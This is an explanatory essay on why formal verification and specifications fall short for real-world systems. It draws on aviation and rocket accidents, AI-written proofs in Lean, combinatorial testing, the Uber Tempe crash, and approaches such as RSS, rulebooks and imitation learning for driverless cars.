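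In 2009, seL4's proof assumed that the compiler was correct. *What the Proofs Assume*, a page on the project's site, explains that an automatic tool now verifies the compiler's output for some types of processor, so nobody has to trust the compiler there. The remaining assumptions include the correctness of about 340 lines of assembly code on one type of processor, the code that starts the kernel, and the hardware itself. The page also accepts Fetzer's main point, since it says that the proof's predictions no longer apply if a cosmic ray changes a value in memory.

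Fetzer was right about the logic, but we can't infer from his argument how often the assumptions fail. CompCert's incomplete model of the processor is an example of the mismatch he had in mind, and it was one of only two kinds of wrong-code problem that Yang and colleagues found in CompCert. A spare computer can take over after most physical breakdowns, but for machines that act in the outside world, a larger risk comes from assumptions about that world.

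### When the specification holds and the requirement fails

Jackson and Zave, who analysed the zoo turnstile, express the link between a program and the world in one line:

S, K ⊢ R

S is the specification, K is what the developers know about the world, and R is the requirement. The symbol ⊢ means that the statements on its left logically imply the one on its right. Formal verification can prove that a program satisfies S, but R can still fail if some statement in K is false, as with the faster trains at the level crossing.

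A Lufthansa Airbus A320 crashed in this way at Warsaw on 14 September 1993. To stop on a wet runway, an airliner uses ground spoilers, which are panels on the wings that destroy lift and press the wheels down, and reverse thrust from the engines. Both are dangerous in the air. In 1991 a thrust reverser opened on a Lauda Air Boeing 767 as it climbed away from Bangkok, and all 223 people on board died. The requirement for the A320 therefore had two parts:

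- R1: the ground spoilers and reverse thrust never operate in flight.
- R2: they are available as soon as the aircraft is on the runway.

The aircraft's computers had no sensor for "on the runway". They could measure the load on the two main landing-gear legs and the speed of the wheels. In simplified form, S permitted the spoilers when each leg carried at least 6.3 tonnes or the wheels were turning at more than 72 knots. It permitted reverse thrust only when both legs were under load. Two statements about the world connect this to the requirement:

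- K1: in flight, the legs carry no load and the wheels do not turn.
- K2: almost immediately after touchdown, both legs carry a load and the wheels turn fast.

S and K1 imply R1, while S and K2 imply R2.

The crew expected a crosswind, so they came in faster than usual and with the right wing low, but by the time they landed the wind was behind them. The right wheels touched down 770 metres along a 2,800-metre runway. The left leg carried no load until its wheels touched down about nine seconds and 750 metres later. During that time, the right wheels were skimming on a film of water and did not spin up to 72 knots. K2 was false, and the computers blocked both the spoilers and reverse thrust. The pilots could not override the block. The aircraft ran off the end of the runway and hit an embankment, and two of the 70 people on board died.

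The Polish investigators mainly blamed the crew's decisions, but they also criticised the design. The software had met its specification, so proving the program against S would not have helped. Checking the step from S and K2 to R2 would not have helped either, because that step is valid. Somebody had to doubt K2, which required knowing how aircraft land in shifting wind on wet runways. Airbus later reduced the load in S to 2 tonnes per leg. This makes R2 less dependent on a firm landing but slightly reduces the margin for R1.

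An assumption that is true when a program is written can also become false when people reuse the program. On 4 June 1996 the first Ariane 5 rocket broke up about 40 seconds into its flight. Its guidance units ran software from the Ariane 4, which converted a measure of sideways speed into a 16-bit number with a maximum of 32,767. The inquiry board under Jacques-Louis Lions found that the developers had protected four of seven such conversions and left the other three unprotected to save processor time, reasoning that those values could not grow too large. That was true of the Ariane 4, but the Ariane 5 picked up sideways speed much faster, and nobody had put its flight path into the specification. The conversion was part of a calculation that served no purpose after lift-off, but when it failed, the unit shut down. The backup was running identical software and had already shut down in the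 same way.

K can also include statements about people. Boeing's 737 MAX had a function called MCAS that pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated that the aircraft was climbing too steeply. Boeing assumed that if MCAS activated by mistake, the pilots would recognise the problem and correct it within seconds. On two flights, in October 2018 and March 2019, faulty readings from a single sensor triggered MCAS repeatedly, and both aircraft crashed, killing 346 people in total. The US National Transportation Safety Board (2019) found that Boeing's simulator tests of pilots' reactions had not included the other alarms that the same sensor failure would set off. MCAS worked as specified, but the pilots faced several warnings at once and did not react as Boeing had assumed.

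Three famous accidents are too few to show how common such errors are. Robyn Lutz (1993), in *Analyzing Software Requirements Errors in Safety-Critical, Embedded Systems*, traced the causes of the 387 software errors that engineers had found during the late testing of two spacecraft, Voyager and Galileo. The errors that could have endangered a spacecraft came mostly from gaps between the written requirements and what the spacecraft needed, and from misunderstandings about how the software connected to the rest of the system. Very few of the errors were coding mistakes inside a single module.

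The proportions partly reflect when the errors Lutz studied were found. Programmers had already tested each module separately and removed most of the slips, just as repeated checks in the 1,000-fault example left mainly the shared blind spot. But faults that survive until late testing are the most likely to reach users, so her result still counts against the second claim. Better coding and better proofs would have prevented only a small part of the errors she found.

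### Proofs that AI models write

Formal verification has been so expensive that it has been confined to small, critical programs. AI models are now reducing that cost, but at the start of 2026 they were still much better at writing programs than at proving them correct. In *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?*, Leonardo de Moura (2026), the chief designer of Lean, discussed a C compiler of 100,000 lines that AI agents had written for Anthropic in two weeks, for under $20,000. Asked whether AI could also prove such a compiler correct, he answered "Not yet." Later that year, *CompCert4Lean* (2026) described how parallel coding agents had moved Leroy's compiler, CompCert, to Lean in six weeks. Because the agents were working from an existing compiler, they did not have to decide what a correct compiler is.

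Several benchmarks show the same improvement. *A benchmark for vericoding* (Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues, 2025) tested whether AI models could write programs with proofs from formal specifications. The models succeeded on 82% of the tasks in Dafny, a language whose checker finds much of the proof automatically, but on only 27% in Lean. On tasks that involved only verification, the success rate in Dafny had risen from 68% to 96% in a year.

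Another benchmark, VERINA, consists of 189 tasks in Lean. According to results cited in *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026), OpenAI's o3, released in 2025, wrote correct code for 72.6% of the tasks and correct specifications for 52.3%, but produced a complete proof for only 4.9%. *Isomorphism Is Not Enough* (2026) excludes some tasks because of mistakes in the benchmark, and reports that three newer systems proved 132, 136 and 159 of the 183 tasks that its researchers considered sound. These figures are not strictly comparable with o3's, since some of the newer systems could search for useful theorems and try again.

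AI systems can also prove parts of real software correct. The system in *Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification* proved up to 77.6% of a set of theorems from seL4. People had already chosen those theorems and broken the overall proof into them, so this doesn't mean the system could have done three-quarters of the original 20 person-years of work.

The best test of an AI-written proof so far concerns zlib, a widely used data compression format. Ten AI agents wrote a version in Lean and proved that compressing and then decompressing any data smaller than a gigabyte returns the original. In *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, kirancodes removed the proofs and documentation so that an AI agent would not know the code was verified, then had the agent attack it. In about 105 million runs with deliberately awkward inputs, the agent found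 no memory faults in the verified code, but it found two bugs elsewhere. One was in the part that reads archive files, which nobody had proved anything about. A 156-byte file could list an enormous size for its contents, and the program crashed when it tried to reserve that much memory. The other bug was in the Lean runtime, the supporting code that every Lean program depends on.

Yang and colleagues found the same pattern in CompCert, so proofs by AI agents seem to give the same kind of protection as proofs by people. They also depend on the proof assistant working correctly. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes a fault in Lean that made it accept a short, false proof of the theorem. The fault affected every stable version up to 4.33.1, and Lean's developers have since fixed it. One defence is to run a proof through several separately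 written checkers, and a presentation by Lean (2026) lists at least four.

The theorem about zlib would also hold for a "compressor" that returned its input unchanged, paired with a "decompressor" that did the same, even though this would save no space. The agents did not exploit this gap, and they proved other properties too. But someone has to notice what a theorem leaves out, and that becomes a larger share of the work as proofs become easier to produce. *Intent Formalization* (2026) argues that turning people's intentions into formal specifications is now the central problem, because many developers accept AI-written code with little or no review.

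AI models can draft specifications too, but somebody has to check the drafts. Taking the most common of several drafts can fail for the reason Knight and Leveson identified, which is that separate attempts can share a mistake. In an example from *Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages* (2026), 8 of 30 drafts made the same mistake and only 5 were correct, so the most common draft was wrong. The paper proposes having a model write the specification separately in two formal languages and accepting it only if a program can prove the two versions equivalent. This would catch a mistake that depends on the language, but not one that comes from misreading the request.

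People are not a dependable safeguard either. *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (2026) describes a study in which programmers read a plain description of what a function should do and judged whether formal statements about it, written by an AI model, were correct. The programmers judged poorly and were too confident in their answers.

An older program can sometimes serve as the specification. In *Agentic Verified Optimization of Real-World Software* (2026), AI agents rewrite existing code to run faster and prove that the new version is equivalent to the old one. Nobody has to write a new specification, but the method preserves any mistakes in the old code. A faster version of the barrier program, proved equivalent to the original, would still raise the barrier in front of the second train.

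The second claim is therefore strongest for programs such as sorters, compilers and compressors. The requirement for these programs concerns only data inside the computer, so K is almost empty and a short specification can state nearly all of it. The claim is weaker for an aircraft or a level crossing, where K has to cover wet runways, faster trains and the reactions of pilots. An AI model might suggest a fact that the engineers have missed, but they need trials on real runways to find out whether a wheel will spin up on a flooded one, and a proof can only assume the answer.

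## Why driving situations cannot be listed in full

The third claim is that people can specify the situations a program will meet. They can do this for the level-crossing barrier, because its program receives only signals from four sensors. A car's cameras can also produce only a finite number of images, but nobody can state the right response to an image without knowing what is in front of the car.

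Developers of driverless cars still need some version of this claim. ISO 21448, the standard for hazards that arise without anything breaking, calls for engineers to discover dangerous situations through repeated experiments. But Koopman and Widen point out that it also relies on the assumption that engineers can make the specification complete enough before release. Four difficulties prevent them from fully completing it. Whether an incomplete specification is good enough depends on how often the missing situations occur, which is the subject of the fourth claim.

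### The number of combinations

Suppose developers describe every driving situation by 20 features, such as the weather, the height of the sun, the road surface and the clothes of the nearest pedestrian, and allow five values for each. *Combinatorial Testing* (Bryce, Lei and colleagues, 2010) gives the number of combinations for a system of this size as 5^20, or 95,367,431,640,625. A simulator that ran one combination per second would need about three million years.

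Testers can cover every pair of values instead of every full combination. Each test sets all 20 features at once, so it covers 190 pairs of features. With five values per feature, there are 190 × 25 = 4,750 possible pairs of values, and as few as 45 well-chosen tests can include them all. This works well when one or two particular values are enough to cause a failure. In the medical devices that Bryce and colleagues discuss, testing all pairs would have exposed 97% of the known failures, but in a set of network security programs it would have exposed only 62%.

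The rest need three or more values together. For example, a car's cameras might lose sight of a pedestrian only if the sun is low, the road is wet and the pedestrian is wearing pale clothes. The 45 tests include each pair of these conditions, but the pairs may occur in three different tests, and the car would pass all three. There are 1,140 ways to choose three features and 125 combinations of values for each choice, which makes 142,500 three-way combinations. One test covers 1,140 of them, so 45 tests cover at most 51,300 and miss at least 64%.

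Testers can also cover combinations of more than two features. Kuhn, Kacker and Lei (2010), in *Practical Combinatorial Testing*, report that every failure in the programs they and others had studied involved six or fewer variables. Covering all six-way combinations of the 20 features would take at least 15,625 tests, which is quite feasible in simulation. The 95 trillion combinations would then matter much less than they seem to.

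However, those programs were browsers, servers, databases and the like. It is a large assumption that a trained network behaves similarly, because its output can depend on thousands of pixels at once. Kuhn and colleagues also warn that testers have to reduce continuous quantities to a few values and know the right result for every test. Testers who try speeds of 30 and 40 miles an hour can miss a fault that appears only at 34.

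The method also combines only the features that somebody has thought of. In *How Many Operational Design Domains, Objects, and Events?*, Koopman and Fratrik (2019) published a long list of features of driving situations and wrote that any such list was unlikely to be complete. Their list includes funeral processions, wind-blown objects, low-flying aircraft, civilians directing traffic, and the chairs that people in some cities put in the road to reserve a parking space.

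In *Systematizing the Unusual*, Czarnecki (2026) made a more methodical attempt to list hazards. He paired words such as "exploding" and "unsecured" with things found on or near roads, such as manholes and cargo, and searched public video for real examples. His catalogue lists more than 300 hazardous conditions, drawn from over 1,000 recordings. For manholes, it lists bouncing covers, fires, explosions and a person climbing out. The search can also turn up hazards that the word pairs did not suggest. Czarnecki thinks it is impossible to anticipate every hazard and recommends designing for broad categories instead.

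### The same sign with two meanings

Even a complete list of objects would not settle what a car should do. In *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, Koopman compares two scenes that each contain a person, a pole and a stop sign. In one, the pole is fixed in the ground and a pedestrian is resting a hand on it. The car should stop, let the pedestrian cross if they want to, and then go. In the other, a road worker is holding the pole. The car should stop and wait until the worker turns the sign to its "slow" side.

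Any reasonable set of training examples contains people, poles and stop signs. The relevant feature here is whether the pole is fixed, and the developers can add that to their list. But a parked car may hide the foot of the pole, in which case the software has to rely on other clues, such as a high-visibility jacket or evidence of roadworks. These clues can mislead, because the roadworks may be round the corner and a pedestrian may be wearing the jacket. A map of the permanent signs would help, though it may be out of date.

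Each clue depends on a statement about the world, as it did with the zoo turnstile, and in driving these statements are only usually true. For example, people in high-visibility jackets who hold stop signs are usually directing traffic.

Koopman gives more examples from the roads outside schools. When a crossing guard holds out a stop paddle, cars have to wait, but when the paddle hangs loosely at the guard's side, it means nothing. A student may be wearing a T-shirt with a large stop sign printed on it. To cover such cases, a list has to include the relations between objects as well as the objects. One hundred kinds of object make 4,950 pairs, and the objects in each pair can be related in many ways. One may be holding the other, leaning on it, hiding it or towing it.

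### Rules and their exceptions

Developers could write rules that each cover many situations, but they could not list every exception to those rules. For example, a car should not cross the solid line in the middle of the road, but it may need to if a lorry has broken down and is blocking the lane. An exception for passing stopped vehicles needs its own conditions. The oncoming lane must be clear, the road must be visible far enough ahead, and the stopped vehicle must not be about to move off or waiting for a child to cross. Each condition is easy to write down, but it is always possible to think of another.

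John McCarthy, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, called this the qualification problem. In *Circumscription* (1980), he considered when someone can cross a river in a rowing boat. The boat needs oars and rowlocks, which must be unbroken and fit each other. He pointed out that adding more and more such conditions would make a rule almost impossible to use, and that anyone could still think of one that was missing.

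Under Britain's Highway Code, a driver may cross double white lines where the nearer line is solid, if necessary and provided the road is clear, to pass a stationary vehicle or to overtake a bicycle, horse or road maintenance vehicle travelling at 10 miles an hour or less. A mobility scooter travelling at 4 miles an hour is none of these, although the same reasoning seems to apply to it. A lorry waiting at a lowered level-crossing barrier is a stationary vehicle, and the lane beside it is clear because the barrier is holding back the oncoming traffic. A programmer would have to define "necessary" in a way that rules out passing that lorry, which no sensible driver would think necessary.

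More careful definitions help only up to a point. The philosopher Friedrich Waismann argued in *Verifiability* (1945) that most of our concepts have an "open texture", meaning that however carefully we define a word, a case may arise in which we don't know whether to apply it. His example was an animal that looked like a cat but then grew gigantic.

The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart applied the idea to law, using the example of a rule that forbids vehicles in a public park. The rule clearly covers cars, but may or may not cover bicycles, roller skates or toy cars. In *The Concept of Law* (1961), Hart gave two reasons for such gaps. Lawmakers cannot foresee every combination of facts, so their aims are also partly unsettled. They wanted a quiet and safe park, but they have not decided how much quiet to give up for a child's enjoyment of an electric toy car until the case arises.

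Hart's second reason raises a harder problem than McCarthy's. The condition about oars was known and somebody forgot to write it down, but the question of the toy car may have no answer until somebody chooses one. Suppose the lorry has broken down just before a bend, and an ambulance is stuck behind a driverless car. The car could make room by crossing the solid line, but it might meet an oncoming vehicle. The people who wrote the rule may never have considered how much risk is acceptable to let an ambulance through. A human driver decides on the spot, and a court can review the decision later. A programmer has to decide in advance or leave the decision to a trained network, in which case nobody may know what the car will do until it does it.

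### Changing roads and people's reactions to the car

Even if developers completed a list, it would soon be out of date. Koopman and Fratrik's 2019 list included delivery robots, which few engineers would have thought of a decade earlier. Customs also vary from place to place, so a car trained in Phoenix may never have encountered two that Koopman describes. One is the "Pittsburgh left", in which a driver turning left goes ahead of the oncoming traffic as the light turns green. In the other, students run across a busy road from their bus when a lecture is about to start.

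Recordings of ordinary traffic show how people behave around human drivers, but a driverless car also changes that behavior. If pedestrians learn that it always stops for them, they have less reason to wait for a gap. Other drivers may misjudge a car that brakes when a human driver would not.

Uber's test cars may have provoked such reactions. NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) counts 37 crashes and incidents in automated mode between September 2016 and March 2018, apart from the fatal crash it investigates. In 33 of them another vehicle hit the Uber car, 25 times from behind. Without a comparable figure for human drivers, these numbers don't show that the cars' behaviour caused the crashes. But in two other incidents a passer-by vandalised a stopped car, and it would be hard to estimate how often that happens from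 recordings of ordinary driving.

Developers cannot finish describing the traffic before they design the car, because each new version may behave differently and people may then respond to it differently.

### The crash in Tempe

The fatal crash happened in Tempe, Arizona, on the evening of 18 March 2018. Uber was testing its automated driving system in a modified Volvo, with one employee in the driver's seat to supervise. The car was on its second lap of an 11.2-mile test route, travelling at about 44 miles an hour on a dry road with street lighting. A 49-year-old woman was crossing the road from the left, pushing a bicycle, about 115 metres from the nearest crosswalk. Signs on the wide central strip prohibited crossing there, but the strip also had a decorative brick pattern that looked like a path.

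The software first detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact, when the car was about 107 metres away. It was designed to label each object as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicycle or "other", and to predict the object's path from its earlier positions and a goal typical of its label. For a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane, that goal was usually to continue along the lane. The software treated an object labelled "other" as stationary. Whenever a label changed, the software discarded the object's earlier positions.

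The software could assign the goal of crossing the road to a pedestrian near a crosswalk, but it was designed to assign no goal to pedestrians elsewhere. It might still predict that such a person would cross, but only if it kept classifying them as a pedestrian long enough to work out how they were moving, and it never classified the woman as a pedestrian.

| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path and response |
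|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | Not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary, because the new label had no history |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Continuing along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle and other, alternating several times | Alternating between stationary and continuing along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Continuing along the next lane |
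| 1.5 | Other | Stationary and partly in the car's lane; the software planned to steer round her |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path; too late to steer round her, and the software held back braking for one second |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path; an alarm sounded and the software planned to slow down gradually |
| 0.02 | | The supervisor took the steering wheel, at 39 miles an hour |

The car was still almost 50 metres away 2.5 seconds before impact. By simple arithmetic, it could have stopped in a little over 40 metres within Uber's limits on automatic braking. The sensors had detected the woman in time, but the software predicted that she would travel along the road, although she was walking across it.

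Uber's engineers built in the one-second delay because they worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently. In an emergency, the software waited while it checked the hazard and gave the supervisor time to act. After the delay, it would brake hard only if this could still prevent the collision, not just to make an unavoidable one less severe. Uber also had the Volvo's own emergency braking switch off in automated mode, partly because the two systems' radars could interfere with each other. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movements, assuming that its sensors worked perfectly. Its system avoided her in 17 of them and slowed the car to less than 10 miles an hour in the other three.

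The supervisor was streaming a television show on her phone. She looked down about six seconds before the impact and up again about one second before it. NTSB investigators named her failure to watch the road as the probable cause, and also blamed Uber's poor risk assessment and weak oversight of its supervisors. Other contributing factors were the pedestrian's decision to cross there while impaired by drugs, and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing.

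This situation was easy to foresee. Uber's supervisors told investigators that they met people crossing outside crosswalks during tests, and they had practised for it with motorised dummies. The company's cars had driven this route about 50,000 times. One part of the company was training people to expect these crossings, while another had left them out of the software. The crash is therefore weak evidence that driving situations are impossible to list, but it shows that developers can leave out a common one.

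Restricting the conditions in which the cars drove didn't prevent the omission. Uber had limited the tests to routes it had already mapped, at no more than 45 miles an hour and never in heavy rain or snow. These limits excluded unfamiliar roads and bad weather, but a car can encounter pedestrians on a city street at any speed.

After the crash, Uber changed the software to allow for pedestrians crossing the road anywhere and to keep an object's history when its label changed. Uber also removed the one-second delay. When the company simulated the crash with a version from September 2018, the software recognised the woman as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original moment of impact and braked in time. Uber ran this simulation itself, on the case its engineers had been studying, so the result shows only that they had fixed this omission. The city also replaced the brick pattern with rocks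 that are hard to walk on.

### Human drivers have no list either

People learn to drive without studying exploding manholes, yet most drivers would brake if they saw one. If people can drive without a complete list of possible situations, it seems unfair to require one for self-driving cars.

Koopman suggests that when people meet something new, they rely on a general understanding of the world that extends beyond their own experience. They can also sense that something is wrong and slow down to think. A driver who sees smoke rising from the road can slow down without knowing what is burning. Czarnecki similarly credits people's general perception and reasoning, but adds that their reactions are not always the best.

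According to the NTSB, an attentive supervisor in Tempe would probably have had time to avoid the woman or at least reduce the force of the impact. The supervisor could have braked simply because something was moving steadily across the road towards her lane, without first deciding whether it was a pedestrian or a cyclist.

Driving well therefore does not require a list of situations, as the objection says. Koopman thinks machine learning has no common sense and imitates it unevenly. That may be too strong for the newest systems, and none of the four difficulties rules out software that handles new situations as well as a person does.

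But the third claim was also supposed to help engineers check the program. A car might respond sensibly to a situation that nobody has listed, but its developers have no specified response to compare with the car's, and they may not think to test the situation.

We let people drive after a test that lasts less than an hour and covers only a few situations. The test is a weak check, and newly qualified drivers crash more often than experienced ones. It works as well as it does because examiners already know a lot about people. For example, if a candidate stops for a pedestrian in a black coat, the examiner can assume the candidate would also stop for one in a yellow coat.

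Koopman's team found that an early perception system had trouble detecting people in bright yellow clothing, apparently because its training had not included rain or roadworks. Developers can add yellow coats to the training examples and tests, but they cannot assume, as an examiner of human drivers can, that success in one situation will carry over to others that look much the same to a person. To show that a car can handle situations missing from their list, they need either a specification general enough to cover those situations or a driving record long enough to include many of them.

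## Ways to specify driving without listing every situation

A general rule can cover situations that nobody has listed. A driver who stays far enough back to stop when the car ahead brakes doesn't need to know whether it braked for a dog in the road, a burst tyre or an exploding manhole. Developers and regulators have also tried limiting where and when the car drives, training it on examples, and holding it to the standard of a good human driver. All of these approaches cover far more situations than a list could, but each relies on something that people still have to supply or check.

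### A safe distance from the car ahead

Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), who worked at the driver-assistance company Mobileye, proposed general rules called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*. They distrusted lists of scenarios because developers can tune a car to pass those scenarios without making it better at any others. RSS expresses five common-sense rules mathematically: don't hit the car in front, don't cut in recklessly, don't insist on right of way, take care where the view is limited, and avoid a crash if you can do so without causing another.

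RSS is meant to produce a car that never causes a crash and that allows for reasonable mistakes by other drivers. Its rules cannot prevent every crash, because a car surrounded by traffic cannot avoid another car that swerves into it.

The rule about the car in front is the easiest to work out. Suppose two cars are travelling in one lane at 20 metres a second (about 45 miles an hour), and the front car suddenly brakes at 8 m/s², losing 8 metres a second of speed every second. The rear car takes one second to respond and, in the worst case, accelerates at 3 m/s² during that second. It then brakes at 4 m/s².

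1. During the response, the rear car travels 20 + ½ × 3 = 21.5 metres and reaches 23 metres a second.
2. A car that brakes steadily at a rate b from a speed v stops in v²/2b metres, so the rear car needs another 23²/8 = 66.1 metres.
3. The front car stops after 20²/16 = 25 metres.
4. The gap must therefore be at least 21.5 + 66.1 − 25 = 62.6 metres, or about 63.

The general formula for the safe gap d is:

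d = vρ + ½aρ² + (v + aρ)²/2b − w²/2c

Here v and w are the speeds of the rear and front cars, ρ is the response time, a is the rear car's acceleration during that time, and b and c are the braking rates of the rear and front cars. In this example the rear car is faster from the moment the front car brakes, so the gap keeps shrinking until both cars stop, and we only need to compare where they stop.

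Under RSS, the rear car must respond in this way whenever the gap falls below d, and keep braking until the gap is safe again or the car has stopped. Each such episode ends without a collision, so the car never hits the car ahead, however many episodes occur. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) reports a machine-checked proof of this for movement along a lane. Other vehicles don't complicate the calculation much, because each one puts a limit on how hard the car may accelerate, and a car that obeys the strictest limit obeys them all.

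The dog and the manhole appear nowhere in the proof, which is what makes the rule general. But the proof does depend on the assumed response time, acceleration and braking rates. In Jackson and Zave's terms, these belong to K, what the developers know about the world. Changing them changes the answer a great deal, even though the speeds stay the same:

| Rear car's braking | Front car's braking | Safe gap at 20 m/s |
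|---|---|---|
| 4 m/s² | 8 m/s² | 63 m |
| 6 m/s² | 8 m/s² | 41 m |
| 4 m/s² | 10 m/s² | 68 m |
| 4 m/s² | Stops instantly | 88 m |

The proof is valid for every row. Suppose the developers assume their car can brake at 6 m/s², so it keeps a gap of 41 metres. If worn tyres limit its braking to 4 m/s², then in the worst case it hits the stationary car in front at about 13 metres a second, or 30 miles an hour.

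The front car's braking is even harder to know, since the rear car cannot inspect its brakes. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues note that developers could assume the worst and treat every car ahead as if it were standing still, but traffic could not flow normally with gaps that long. The formula does not determine how much risk to accept in return for shorter gaps, and Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues argue that regulators should set the values.

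### Ranking rules that conflict

When a lorry breaks down in front of a driverless car, the rule against crossing the solid line conflicts with the aim of completing the trip. *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (Censi, Slutsky and colleagues, 2019) described how the self-driving company nuTonomy handled such conflicts.

Each rule in the system scores every possible outcome. The score is zero if the car complies and rises with the seriousness of the violation. For a speed limit, the score might be the time the car spends above it. For a collision with a person, it might be the energy the impact transfers to the person's body. The software can therefore compare outcomes even when all of them are bad.

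A rulebook is a set of such rules with an order of priority. If the order is complete, the car chooses between two paths by finding the highest-ranked rule on which their scores differ and taking the path that does better on it. For example, a car going too fast to stop before an obstacle will cross a double line to avoid it, without a written exception for that obstacle, because the rule against collisions ranks above the rule about lines.

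The order of the rules can matter a lot. In one experiment, researchers gave the planning software false information that two vehicles had suddenly appeared about 12 metres ahead, one in each lane, moving slowly towards the car. At 9.5 metres a second, the car could not stop in time. When the rulebook treated all collisions alike, the software planned to swerve into the opposite lane and hit the vehicle there, because the longer path left more room to brake. When the rulebook gave priority to avoiding collisions that would be the car's own fault, the software kept the car in its lane, where it would hit the vehicle on the wrong side of the road at a higher speed but be less to blame.

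Censi and colleagues think engineers should not make such choices alone. They want national or global regulations to set the most important priorities after a public debate. They think human safety must come first, and regard all other priorities as open to discussion.

A rulebook needs far fewer rules than the trillions of combinations in the previous section. nuTonomy's working rulebooks had about 15 rules, for driving within a limited operating domain. The researchers estimated that about 200 would cover all the driving rules of Massachusetts or Singapore, including rare ones such as not scaring farm animals.

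Correcting an omission is harder than you might expect from the small number of rules. Censi and colleagues prove that adding a rule at the very bottom of the order leaves all existing preferences between outcomes intact. A rule inserted higher up can reverse some of them. A forgotten safety rule belongs near the top, so developers who add one may have to recheck many decisions they had already approved.

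A ranking also doesn't determine whether a rule applies. If a rule against staying behind a blockage ranks above the rule about the solid line, somebody still has to define "blockage" to exclude the lorry waiting at the level crossing.

### Traffic law in formal logic

Researchers can start from existing traffic law instead of inventing rules. *Integrating Legal and Logical Specifications in Perception, Prediction, and Planning* (2025) surveys attempts to translate traffic rules into temporal logic, a notation for statements about the order and timing of events. Examples include German rules on following distance and overtaking, provisions of the Vienna Convention on road traffic, and a machine-readable highway code. A program can then check a planned path against the rules, and in some versions it can also calculate how narrowly the path complies.

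The survey illustrates the notation with a rule that if the light is red, the car must eventually stop before the intersection. A car that stops and then drives through the red light has obeyed this rule as written. The recalled Waymo cars that stopped for school buses and set off again too early would have satisfied a rule of the same form. A usable version must also state how long the car has to wait.

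Some words in traffic law have no exact formal equivalent. *SanDRA* (2025) describes a system in which a language model proposes what the car should do and a separate program checks the proposal against formal traffic rules. One of these rules comes from the German traffic code, which says the gap to the vehicle ahead must generally be large enough to stop safely even if that vehicle brakes suddenly. The formal rule replaces "suddenly" with an assumed braking rate, so it needs the same sort of numbers as RSS, but there is no number for "generally".

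*Knowledge Integration Strategies in Autonomous Vehicle Prediction and Planning* (2025) describes defeasible deontic logic, which is better suited to exceptions because a rule holds unless another rule overrides it. This logic could express the permission to cross a solid line to pass a slow horse, but somebody still has to think of that situation in advance. The same survey describes a tool that uses language models to translate traffic rules into logic. That would save a lot of work, but the study of programmers found that people are poor judges of formal statements written by AI models.

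In an international regulation on driver-assistance systems, published on EUR-Lex, regulators acknowledge that full compliance with traffic rules may not be achievable for some manoeuvres, because the rules are complex and differ between countries. They rely on the human driver to make up for this, so the same approach can't work in a car without a driver.

### Limiting where and when the car drives

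Developers can also leave situations out of the specification by keeping the car away from them. A car that operates only in Phoenix does not need rules for snowdrifts. The previous section's example had 20 features with five values each. If the operating domain excludes two of the five values for ten of the features, the number of combinations falls by more than 99%, from 95 trillion to about 577 billion, which is still far too many to list.

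The car also has to recognise the limits. It can easily check the time, its own speed and its position on a map, but weather is harder. If fog hides everything more than 60 metres away, the sensors detect no objects beyond that distance, just as they would on an empty road. The software could look for a road sign that its map shows 100 metres ahead and treat a failure to detect it as evidence of fog, although a lorry might be hiding the sign or someone might have removed it. Jackson and Zave's restriction on specifications applies here too, so a limit is useful only if it can be defined in terms of what the car senses.

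Conditions can also change faster than the car can respond. Koopman and Widen argue that an automated driving system needs an acceptably safe response when an unforeseen event suddenly forces it out of its operating domain. For example, if a car designed for light rain is crossing a long bridge when a cloudburst begins, it has to keep driving until it finds somewhere safe to stop. Its developers therefore have to specify some driving in heavy rain, even though they meant to exclude it.

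The list of limits can itself be incomplete. Koopman and Widen describe an incident in which a group of driverless taxis became stranded, apparently because people at a nearby concert, on a different street, had overloaded the mobile phone network. An operating domain that covered only roads, weather and speeds would not have ruled out driving that evening.

Limits also fail if nothing enforces them. Koopman and Widen cite at least 14 crashes with emergency vehicles, which injured 15 people and killed one, involving cars with a driving automation system that relied on human supervision. The common theme was that the system did too little to prevent its use outside the operating domain and to make drivers watch the road. The eventual recall did not concern one reproducible fault in the system's behaviour.

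### Learning from examples

Drivers pass a lorry that has broken down but wait behind one that has stopped at a level crossing, even if they couldn't write a rule that separates the two cases. Recordings of their driving still contain the distinction. In imitation learning, developers train a network to produce the path the human driver took in each recording. The recordings then serve as an implicit specification, because they determine what the car should do without anyone stating it.

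This specification includes habits that nobody would choose to write down. Koopman and Widen mention the recall of a driving automation system that its maker had programmed to roll illegally through stop signs at up to 5.6 miles an hour. The maker had made a decision that a regulator could find and reverse. A network could learn the same habit from recordings of ordinary drivers without anyone deciding on it.

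Recordings also contain little information about situations they do not include. Two networks can match every recording equally well and still respond differently to a new situation. The recordings cannot show whether either response is wrong, so a person has to look at the situation and judge.

Waymo has published a set of recordings for this purpose. *WOD-E2E* (2025) describes 4,021 segments of driving, about 12 hours in total, which the company selected because they show challenging situations that occur less than 0.03% of the time. If that figure is a share of driving time, collecting 12 hours of such situations would take at least 40,000 hours of ordinary driving.

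Researchers had usually scored a network's planned path by its distance from the path the driver took. This is unfair when there are several good options. A driver may have steered left around a fallen ladder, but steering right or stopping could have been just as safe. For the new dataset, human raters judge possible paths, and the score depends on how well the network's plan matches their preferences. The raters can recognise a good response to a fallen ladder without a rule about ladders.

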